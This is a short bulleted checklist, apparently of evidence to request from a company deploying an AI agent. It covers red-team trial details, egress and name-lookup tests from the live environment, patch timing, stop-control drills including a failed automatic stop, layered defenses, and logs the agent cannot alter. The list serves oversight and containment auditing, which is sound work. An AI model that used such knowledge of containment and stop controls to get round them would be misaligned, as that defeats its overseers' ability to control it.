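- For any test, the number of distinct trials, who or what did the attacking, what access they had, and how testers confirmed each result.
- The result of a recent attempt to connect to the outside, including by name lookup, from inside the live environment.
- The time between the release and installation of recent security patches, and a list of components that no longer receive any.
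- A record of changes to settings and connections since the last test, and which tests the company repeated afterwards.
- A timed drill of the stop control, including one in which the automatic stop fails.
- A list of what the layers share, and a test that starts with one layer already lost.
- Activity logs in storage that neither the agent nor its operators can alter.
- The scope and dates of any outside review, what the company could remove from the published version, and which repairs the reviewers checked themselves.
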